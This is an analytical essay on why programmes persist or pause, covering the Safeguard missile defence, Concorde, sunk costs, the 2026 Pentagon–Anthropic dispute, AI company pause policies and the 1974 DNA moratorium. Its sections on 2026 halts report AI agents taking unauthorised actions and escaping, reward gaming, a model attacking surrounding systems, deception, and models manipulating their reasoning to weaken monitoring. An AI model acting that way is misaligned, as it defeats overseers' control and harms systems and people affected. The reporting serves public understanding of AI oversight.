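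Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, who had both worked on the hydrogen bomb, published the main technical objections in 1968. An attacker could hide warheads among cheap decoys, or blind the radars by exploding a warhead high above them, and either would cost less than the defence. People in Boston, Chicago and Seattle objected because the Army planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes. In March 1969 Richard Nixon moved the sites away from cities, renamed the system Safeguard and assigned it to protect American missile silos instead. Safeguard kept most of Sentinel's equipment. Critics pointed out that its few large radars were much easier to destroy than the silos.

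So the government kept the hardware but changed its purpose, as one would expect of a programme that continued because of its commitments. The Pentagon also had trouble naming independent scientists who had endorsed the new plan. David Packard, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, told senators that he had consulted the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky. Panofsky then testified that the two had met by chance at an airport and that he opposed Safeguard.

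Experts were not unanimous, though. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter thought a Soviet attack could leave only about 5% of America's Minuteman missiles intact, whereas George Rathjens, an opponent of Safeguard, had put the figure at 25%. In 1971 a committee of the Operations Research Society of America sided with Wohlstetter and criticised the opponents' analysis, although other scientists thought the society should not have judged them.

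On 6 August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment to stop Safeguard, and the amendment failed. Robert Bernstein and William Anthony found in 1974 that a senator's general ideology predicted the votes on Safeguard far better than the economic benefit to the senator's state. This is evidence against the idea that spreading subcontracts across many districts wins votes for a programme, at least for Safeguard.

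A year later an attempt to limit the system's expansion failed by 52 votes to 47. Nixon's supporters now argued that the United States needed Safeguard as a bargaining chip in arms talks with the Soviet Union, which made the unfinished sites a reason to keep building. They may have been right, since the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited each country to two sites, later reduced to one. The Army abandoned a half-built site in Montana. The United States spent nearly $6 billion on the system. Its single site, in North Dakota, became fully operational on 1 October 1975, but the House of Representatives voted to close it the next day, and it ran for only a few months.

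The scientists had failed to stop the first sites, but the country built only one of the 12 that Nixon had proposed. Momentum kept Safeguard going for six years despite its critics, but could not save it once a treaty had limited it to 100 interceptors, too few to matter against the growing number of Soviet warheads. Research on missile defence continued, and in 1983 it received much more money under the Strategic Defense Initiative.

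### "Any lawful use"

A buyer can also dictate what a supplier must allow. In a January 2026 memo on AI strategy, Pete Hegseth, head of the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (Department of War, 2026).

Anthropic already had an agreement with the department worth up to $200 million, and defence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that in autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on military use. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable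 enough to run weapons without human control, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing either ban.

On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

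The penalty went far beyond the loss of a $200 million contract, which a company can make up with other customers. Anthropic told the court that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

#### What staff said

Employees at rival companies took Anthropic's side. The February letter urging Google and OpenAI to refuse the same demands grew from just over 200 signatures to nearly 900 (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon anyway, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work, resigned over it. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which they signed in a personal capacity (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*).

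In April, hundreds of Google's AI researchers asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. They warned in their letter, which appears in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026), that "these systems can centralize power and that they do make mistakes". Google accepted the Pentagon's terms within days. About a thousand people had signed by early May, according to a DeepMind researcher quoted anonymously in Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). The researcher said many staff did not know about the deal because the company had never clearly told them.

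The employees who made Google leave Project Maven in 2018 had more leverage. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had since weakened staff, and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists where staff had organised. Google's managers could also point to competitors that had accepted the same terms, and to what had happened to the one company that refused. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies, including SpaceX, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, that agreed to "lawful operational use" of their AI on classified networks.

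Under Google's contract, its AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon, so staff who wanted limits on use didn't get enforceable ones. One of the experts, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, also read the contract as obliging Google to remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful.

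#### Where the dispute stands

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She noted that the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, an official emailed Amodei about a contract, saying "we are very close here". She found this inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. Her ruling left the department free to stop buying from Anthropic.

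On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's challenge to the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

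The department has a serious argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses leaves commanders unsure what their tools will do. Many people who distrust the Pentagon would also rather have elected governments than software companies decide how armies fight. This is a reason to choose a different supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help the department do, but it does not explain why companies that sell boots to the Army should have to stop using Claude.

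This dispute concerned permitted uses, not the speed of development. Anthropic could have kept both bans and trained new models as fast as it liked, and it announced its more powerful Mythos model in April, while the lawsuits were under way. Hegseth also demanded in his memo that the military have the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Delaying a release would not breach that condition, but it might make a company look worse than its competitors when the Pentagon next chooses a supplier. The dispute is good evidence that a large customer can override what staff want, but only indirect evidence about why staff can't slow development.

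### Technological momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes thought that technological systems acquire momentum for reasons that go beyond any one contract. A system, in his sense, includes people and institutions as well as machines. An electricity network, for example, includes power stations and cables, the engineers trained to run it, the companies that own it, the banks that lent to it and the laws that regulate it. People can shape a young system fairly easily. As it grows, more people depend on its continuing in the same direction, and it starts to influence what they do.

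Hughes developed the idea in 1969 from the history of the German chemical industry. Before the First World War, BASF learned to make ammonia by combining nitrogen and hydrogen at high pressure. The war brought huge orders, because ammonia could be turned into explosives. After the war, BASF had plants, chemists and engineers suited to high-pressure work, and it looked for other ways to use them. It made methanol and then, as part of the chemical combine IG Farben, petrol from coal. The petrol was too expensive to compete with imported oil, especially once oil prices fell. In December 1933 IG Farben signed an agreement in which Hitler's government guaranteed a price for it.

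Kurth's production lines received orders because they already existed, whereas the German chemists went looking for a buyer. Hughes did not think the chemists' expertise made the agreement inevitable, and Hitler's government had its own reasons for wanting fuel that an enemy could not blockade. Hughes placed his theory between technological determinism and the view that society freely shapes its tools, and he thought that a big enough shock could redirect even a mature system. A weakness of the theory is that momentum is hard to measure before the outcome is known. Afterwards, one can attribute a programme's survival to high momentum or its collapse to a large shock.

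The theory implies that the timing of practitioners' objections matters. A thousand AI researchers who wanted different rules in 2015 would have faced a few laboratories with modest budgets, whereas in 2026 they face an industry with power stations, long leases and more than a billion users.

### When finishing makes sense

People may also continue because they don't want to admit a mistake. In a 1976 experiment, the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play an executive who gives research money to one of two divisions of a company. Some chose a division themselves and then learned that it had done badly. When they had another $20 million to distribute, they gave that division about $13 million, compared with roughly $9 million from students who had not made the first choice or whose division had done well. Researchers call this escalating commitment.

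In 1985, Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine running a company that had spent 90% of a $10 million budget on a plane that radar could not detect, when a rival began selling a better one. Of those asked, 85% said they would spend the last $1 million to finish the plane. When the question mentioned no earlier spending, only 17% said they would spend $1 million on the same inferior plane. The money already spent, a sunk cost, seems to have made people more willing to continue, though some may have assumed that a plane that was 90% complete was more likely to work.

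Finishing a project is often right even when starting it was a mistake. If a project has used 8 units of a 10-unit budget and the result will be worth 3, stopping now means a loss of 8, while spending the last 2 reduces the loss to 7. An executive who finishes because the result is worth more than the remaining cost has reasoned correctly. Another who finishes because "we have already spent 8" makes the same decision but commits the sunk-cost error. If the result were worth only 1, the first executive would stop and the second would carry on.

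A series of sound decisions can still lead to a large loss. If the last 2 units are not enough and the engineers ask for 2 more, finishing is worthwhile again. After three such requests, the project has cost 16 and is still worth only 3. The executive should have learned from the earlier overruns that "2 more" probably meant 4 or 6.

Contracts can also make it cheaper to finish than to stop. Britain and France agreed to build Concorde, a supersonic airliner, in a treaty of November 1962 that had no cancellation clause. Britain had reportedly wanted a binding agreement because it feared that France would pull out. When a new British government tried to withdraw two years later, its lawyers warned that France could take Britain to the International Court of Justice and win heavy damages, and the government stayed in the project. The two countries had expected to spend £150 million to £170 million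 on development but spent more than £1 billion. Only 14 aircraft went into airline service, all with the two national airlines.

Biologists and economists have called the sunk-cost error the "Concorde fallacy", but the label is partly unfair. In 1964 most of the money was still unspent, so there was little sunk cost to defend, and damages payable to France would have been a future cost of stopping. If finishing costs 2 and yields nothing, while stopping means a penalty of 3, a government that cares only about money should finish. Later decisions are harder to excuse, since the two governments could have agreed to cancel together at any time. By then thousands of jobs in Bristol and Toulouse, and some national pride, depended on the plane.

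Boeing was developing an American supersonic airliner with government money. Garwin, the critic of Safeguard, chaired a White House review that recommended ending the project, and he later testified against it in Congress. In March 1971 Congress refused further funding, and Boeing never finished a prototype. No treaty required the United States to continue, and opponents could try to stop the plane at every budget vote. The Americans were also further behind and had more left to spend, so the treaty probably does not explain the whole difference.

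### What AI companies have promised to spend

AI companies have made much larger commitments. A securities filing in November 2026 showed that Anthropic had promised about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that rate, it would take 13 years to bring in $895 billion. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have together committed more than $3 trillion, including leases of up to 30 years, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*.

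These commitments make stopping expensive, as the Concorde treaty did, though they are not sunk costs because the companies haven't spent the money yet. A company can meet them only if its revenue keeps growing quickly, and customers can easily switch to a competitor with a better model. Anthropic's revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier, so the commitments are less reckless than the 13-year figure makes them look. But executives who made them would still find it hard to accept a year without new models.

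A pause in training need not waste the hardware, however. Suppose a company owns chips worth $40 billion that lose a quarter of their value each year. Leaving them all idle for six months would cost it about $5 billion. It could instead use them to serve existing customers or do safety research, as OpenAI could during its August slowdown. The cost of a short pause would then come mainly from delayed sales and lost customers. Companies that wanted the option to pause could also negotiate the right to postpone deliveries when they sign contracts for new data centres.

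Investors also add pressure. The $2 trillion value reported for Anthropic's planned listing makes sense only if buyers expect enormous profits. A company that announced an open-ended pause shortly before a listing would probably have to accept a much lower price. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors may legally weigh its public mission against shareholders' profits and don't have to put the share price first, but shareholders could still sell.

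Investors can also slow the industry down. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq index fell 5.5%, and Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. If capital becomes scarce, companies will build fewer data centres whatever their researchers think. Such a slowdown would come when investors lost confidence in AI's profits, and the technology might be most dangerous at some other time.

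Even a rational company might finish a model when abandoning it would be better overall. If a model has cost $8 billion, needs another $2 billion and will bring in $3 billion, the company gains $1 billion by finishing it. If finishing also carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost the public $500 billion, the expected harm is $5 billion, five times the company's gain. Teaching the executives about sunk costs wouldn't help, because their decision already ignores the $8 billion. Preventing this outcome would require making them bear some of the harm or giving someone else the power to stop them.

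### The withdrawal order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the order. Anthropic had paid to develop both models and was already offering them, but neither that investment nor competition with China prevented the government from acting.

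In February the same administration had tried to force Anthropic to permit more uses of its models, so it could use its power over the company for either purpose. It also influenced other companies, including OpenAI, which initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at its request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice, although Trump's executive order that month had said it imposed no licensing requirement.

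The withdrawal lasted 19 days, and Anthropic restored both models on 1 July. The order restricted access to finished models, which is much easier to check than whether a company has stopped training new ones. A longer ban would have met more resistance from customers and investors. Still, the government imposed the order on one of the most valuable companies in the country without needing a treaty or a new law.

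## Company promises to pause

The government stopped Anthropic in June 2026, but companies can also try to stop themselves. In 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to halt development if a model became too dangerous for their safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic made its promise depend on what its rivals did. Both companies still halted some training that summer.

### Binding oneself in advance

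A company that makes an if-then commitment names a danger threshold, such as a model being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and promises to stop if a model reaches it without adequate safeguards. The promise is easiest to make early, before anyone has set a launch date. If a model later reaches the threshold, worried staff only have to show that it has. Without the promise, they would have to persuade executives that the danger justifies stopping.

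A company that gains from promising to pause may later lose less by breaking the promise than by keeping it. Suppose a company earns $500 million worth of trust from customers and regulators by promising to pause if a model reaches a set threshold. The pause would cost $2 billion, and there is a 20% chance that the company will have to carry it out. The promise's expected cost is therefore $400 million, so the company makes it. Once a model reaches the threshold, keeping the promise costs the full $2 billion. If breaking it would cost only $600 million in lost trust, a company that cares only about money will break it.

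A company's promise to pause is much weaker if the executives who made it can also change it. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses's plan for passing the Sirens works because his sailors control the rope. They tie him to the mast, under orders not to release him until the ship has passed, however much he begs.

### Anthropic's promise and its revision

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined "AI Safety Levels", sets of safeguards for increasingly capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models became too capable for its safety procedures. Anthropic described the second and third levels in detail but left the fourth and higher levels largely undefined, so its promise was vaguest for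 the most dangerous models.

The promise had some effect. Anthropic (2026) reviewed the policy and credited it with pushing the company to develop better filters against requests about biological and chemical weapons, which it put into use in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and dropped the promise to meet the safety standards whatever other developers did. Anthropic argued, as it did again in June, that stopping alone could help the least careful developers. It also admitted that the thresholds were harder to measure than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory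 trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

In place of the old promise, Anthropic listed two situations in which it would delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the rate of AI progress:

| | Every close rival has strong safeguards | At least one close rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic is clearly ahead** | Delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or loses its lead | The same |
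| **Rivals are close behind** | Delay until its safeguards match theirs | No promise to delay |

Anthropic's policy makes its support for slowing down conditional. The bottom right-hand cell describes the race that most worries people in AI, where one careless competitor would release Anthropic from its promise. Even in the other cells, Anthropic has to be confident about what its rivals are doing, and it warned that it would often lack the information to tell.

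In the LessWrong forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that no lab's safety promises were worth anything. To Anthropic's credit, it changed the policy openly and before it had defined the higher levels, when it could have kept the old wording and set easy standards. But a promise that a company withdraws when it starts to look burdensome offers little protection, even if the company is honest about withdrawing it.

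In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit (Anthropic, 2026). Any company can pause without a policy, so the clarification added no commitment that outsiders could hold Anthropic to.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. The trust can object to a change but can't veto it. However, the trust and the board must both approve any risk report in which Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that its rivals are dangerous too. By 8 July 2026 the company had published four more versions of the policy.

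### OpenAI's threshold

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised to develop a model further only if its risk after safeguards was "high" (the level below "critical") or lower. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced this with a promise to "halt further development" of a model with Critical capabilities until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

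OpenAI therefore decides what will end the halt. In 2025 it had not worked out which safeguards would be enough for a Critical model, and it expected to update the framework before it had such a model. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment". But the revision also tightened one part of the framework by lowering the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. In 2023 a model met that threshold if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in all software without human help. From 2025 it only had to do so in many well-protected critical systems.

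OpenAI had also included an exception based on rivals' actions, ten months before Anthropic did. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first confirm what the rival has done, judge that relaxing them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the rival's.

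At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do about each model. The chief executive or someone he appoints makes the decision and can act without the group, though the board can reverse the decision. Staff can report violations and request summaries of test results, but they can only advise, as the bomb scientists did in 1945.

California's SB 53 gives such promises some legal weight because it requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but they choose most of its contents and can revise it if they publish their reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI both cover their legal duties in documents separate from their voluntary policies. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, includes practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI 2026). A court probably couldn't force either company to keep a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy.

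### What stopped in the summer of 2026

In its June essay, four months after making its promise conditional, Anthropic called for a way to meet the condition, namely the option of a coordinated pause with some means of checking that other developers had stopped too. Days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* pointed out that the same post listed building an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's goals.

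In July and August, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security tests. Both companies then halted some of their work:

| What stopped | How long | What ended the halt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools | From about 20 July, with a limited service back "fairly quickly" | OpenAI checked each kind of work separately and added controls |
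| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | OpenAI strengthened its research systems and monitored more of them |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements were in place |
| OpenAI: work on Astra that fell short of stricter security standards | From 7 August, with much of it still on hold on 18 August | OpenAI moved each task to a more secure system |
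| Anthropic: cyberattack tests of unreleased models | Briefly for its own tests and longer for outside ones, which had resumed by 31 August | Stronger isolation, live monitoring and new rules for outside testers |
| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still on hold on 31 August | A monitor that blocks attempts to escape |

OpenAI described most of its halts on 18 August, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the restart date for the largest run. Anthropic gave its account in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

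Most other work continued. OpenAI kept running smaller training runs and some Astra training that met the new standards. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company's work on customer products also continued. Anthropic stopped only the riskier of its environments, the simulated tasks that a model practises on. Neither company announced a halt to pretraining.

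OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Forlini that the computing needed to investigate the Hugging Face break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The new monitoring is an ongoing expense that adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it covers. Anthropic gave no figure for its halt.

OpenAI published figures on its use of chips after it restricted its Astra-class models on 7 August. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the computing allocated to these models fell by 59.2% in the following week, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing counted, and that the total fell by only about 2%. In the same month,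 OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025.

The restriction therefore slowed one family of models without slowing the company much. That is a success if Astra was the danger, because the work moved to less capable models, but it did very little to slow AI as a whole. The figures cover one week in August, not the earlier two-week pause.

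OpenAI also made a small if-then commitment that gives some of its practitioners more power to decide when to stop work. If its monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If the teams can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

### The releases that followed

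On 1 September OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold for cyberattacks and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later, 27 days after first admitting that it might be Critical.

OpenAI had some evidence for its decision. In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs without production safeguards, whereas Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. The company had other filters meant to catch the rest, and it limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. But OpenAI designed the tests, set the standard and decided that Astra passed. A model may also behave better in a test than elsewhere.

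Whether OpenAI kept its promise to "halt further development" is debatable. It continued some Astra training throughout August and formally rated the model Critical only when it announced that the safeguards were sufficient, so it never stopped all work on a model it had rated Critical. But it began restricting Astra as soon as it could not rule out that rating. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting the framework, which it had expected to update before any model reached Critical.

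Three days after the release, Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". Alignment means making AI systems try to do what people want. One of OpenAI's main ways to check for it is to read the reasoning a model writes out while it works. Pachocki thought this check was becoming less reliable, partly because models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and could do more without writing any reasoning out.

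Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would be common until developers shared safety standards. He wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce commitments like the Preparedness Framework, and wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". He runs OpenAI's research and had signed the employees' statement in July, so his essay shows that support for slowing down had reached the company's leadership.

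Pachocki's essay also shows why support for slowing down may not be enough. He thought the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was that people would need them for defence against other AI. He also wrote that OpenAI was focusing on self-improving AI because this was the only way to stay at the frontier. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) called the defence argument circular because it offers more powerful AI as the answer to the dangers of powerful AI. A company can pursue both defence and caution if it builds defences with the models it has and delays its largest training runs. But Pachocki gave no rule for deciding when the need for defence outweighs the need for caution, so someone who accepts his essay could use it to justify almost any release.

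Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (28 September 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, so customers waited some weeks longer than planned for a new version.

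OpenAI's decision to shelve a planned release is in some ways better evidence of restraint than the August halts, because it acted on its own test results without the model first breaking into another company. But it withheld a product rather than stopping development. It also had a commercial reason, since customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions.

### Why the companies stopped

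The security incidents best explain the first halts. OpenAI stopped the riskiest research runs immediately after the break-in, and Anthropic stopped the tests and training environments most like those that had gone wrong. Both restarted most of this work once they had new controls. If a general wish for slower progress had been the main cause, the halts would probably have covered more kinds of training and lasted until someone was satisfied with the pace.

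OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That may be true of the programme as a whole, since OpenAI had probably already planned some of it, but it is hard to believe about the first halt.

The written threshold explains more of what happened from 7 August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced restrictions on Astra the day after the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. Astra had played no part in the break-in. Without a threshold, executives could have spent weeks debating whether an impressive test result justified stopping anything. Still, the break-in had happened less than three weeks earlier, and OpenAI might have been alarmed enough to restrict Astra without a policy.

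Anthropic attributed its halt to the incidents rather than to a threshold, and nothing in its February policy clearly required it to stop. It had also slowed some work before the summer. In February it undid three days of training after a model began to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, found problems in more than 10% of the environments, and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security and related work. So a company can slow down when its engineers find faults, but outsiders can't predict when it will.

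The evidence that staff opinion influenced the pauses is weaker. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the employees' statement. The statement came too late to cause OpenAI's first halt, but it may have encouraged both companies to keep some work on hold for longer. It probably influenced how they described the halts, since both used the word "pacing". Researchers can also affect decisions without signing anything. In *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, Axios quoted the head of an AI company outside the labs, who described "real concern internally" among researchers.

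Concern for reputation explains why the companies announced their pauses better than it explains why they paused. OpenAI announced its two-week pause after it had ended, and Anthropic announced its own after most of the paused training had resumed. A company that paused mainly to impress people would have announced it at the start. By the time of the announcements, both companies had reasons to look careful, as they were reportedly preparing to list on the stock market. TechSpot noted that, just over a week before OpenAI's announcement, Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down.

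The halts were also commercially convenient. OpenAI's agents had compromised its own research systems as well as other companies', so it needed better security for its own sake. It could move most of the affected computing to other models, and it released Astra soon afterwards. The safety concern may still have been sincere, but the companies have yet to show what they would do if stopping were very expensive.

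### The sceptics' case

Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* (2026) accused the labs of claiming to support a coordinated slowdown while continuing to train and release models. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses as a first step but told Nolan that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

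Adler's point is the hardest to answer. Outsiders relied on the companies to tell them what had stopped, usually weeks later, and could not check independently. Both companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to resume. A rival deciding whether to slow down too could not have relied on halts like these.

The accusation of lip service is less convincing. OpenAI delayed its largest planned run and then withheld a new model. Both companies rebuilt some of their systems and accepted continuing costs. A pause to fix a specific fault should end when the fault is fixed, so resuming training doesn't show that the pause was fake. The sceptics are right that the fixes may have been inadequate, but OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 suggests that its tests could still produce unwelcome results after the summer.

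### Slowing down alone

The claim that no company can slow down alone is false if taken literally. OpenAI stopped some of its most important training in July without any promise from its rivals. Anthropic probably stopped some of its own before OpenAI announced the two-week pause, so neither was responding to a public halt by the other. Both were still among the leading developers in November.

These halts were too short to test the more serious claim, that a company can't stop for long without losing its position. If the nearest rival is three months behind, a two-week halt would use up about 15% of the lead, while a one-year halt would leave the company nine months behind. The halts also overlapped, so each company risked losing less ground to the other.

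Stopping alone makes most sense when a company's own models are the danger. When OpenAI fixes the systems that let its agents escape, those agents become less likely to attack anyone, whatever Anthropic or a Chinese lab does. A company can promise to pause for such fixes without any condition about its rivals. Stopping alone helps much less if the danger is that someone will soon build an AI that improves itself beyond human control, because another developer may build it anyway. Anthropic's argument for making its promise depend on what rivals do is strong for that danger but weak for badly secured training runs.

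## Moratoria in biology: when practitioners did stop

OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their training in 2026 without an agreement, and each decided for itself when to resume. Eleven molecular biologists went further in 1974 by asking every laboratory in the world to stop certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, all of them did. Biologists have since called for halts to research on dangerous viruses, heritable gene editing and mirror-image organisms, with mixed results.

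### The 1974 letter

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA, which bacteria can copy as they multiply. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he dropped the plan.

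Berg's refusal stopped only his own experiment. Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, had developed a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy) that many laboratories wanted. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, some of the people asking for plasmids were planning the kind of tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up two years earlier. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. For experiments with other animal DNA, they asked only for careful planning, and they asked for no limits on other work.

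Berg and colleagues proposed that the halt last until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards and had resolved some of the open questions. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the halt might prevent some worthwhile experiments.

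Several signers were giving up their own work. Cohen and another signer, Herbert Boyer, had made some of the first recombinant plasmids. Because university researchers largely choose their own experiments, the signers could stop much of the work without persuading an executive or a president, whereas the Chicago physicists who petitioned Truman could only advise him.

Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so this can only mean that nobody reported a violation. The claim is still believable, because academic biologists do experiments in order to publish them, and they would have gained nothing from one they could not publish without revealing a violation.

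### Asilomar and the guidelines

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. About 150 scientists attended, along with lawyers and journalists. Most of the scientists wanted to resume the work and argued mainly about the conditions. The scientists agreed almost unanimously to match the precautions to the risk of each experiment. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed cabinets, and others were biological, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The scientists also advised against a few experiments that they thought no existing laboratory could contain. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now opposed restrictions.

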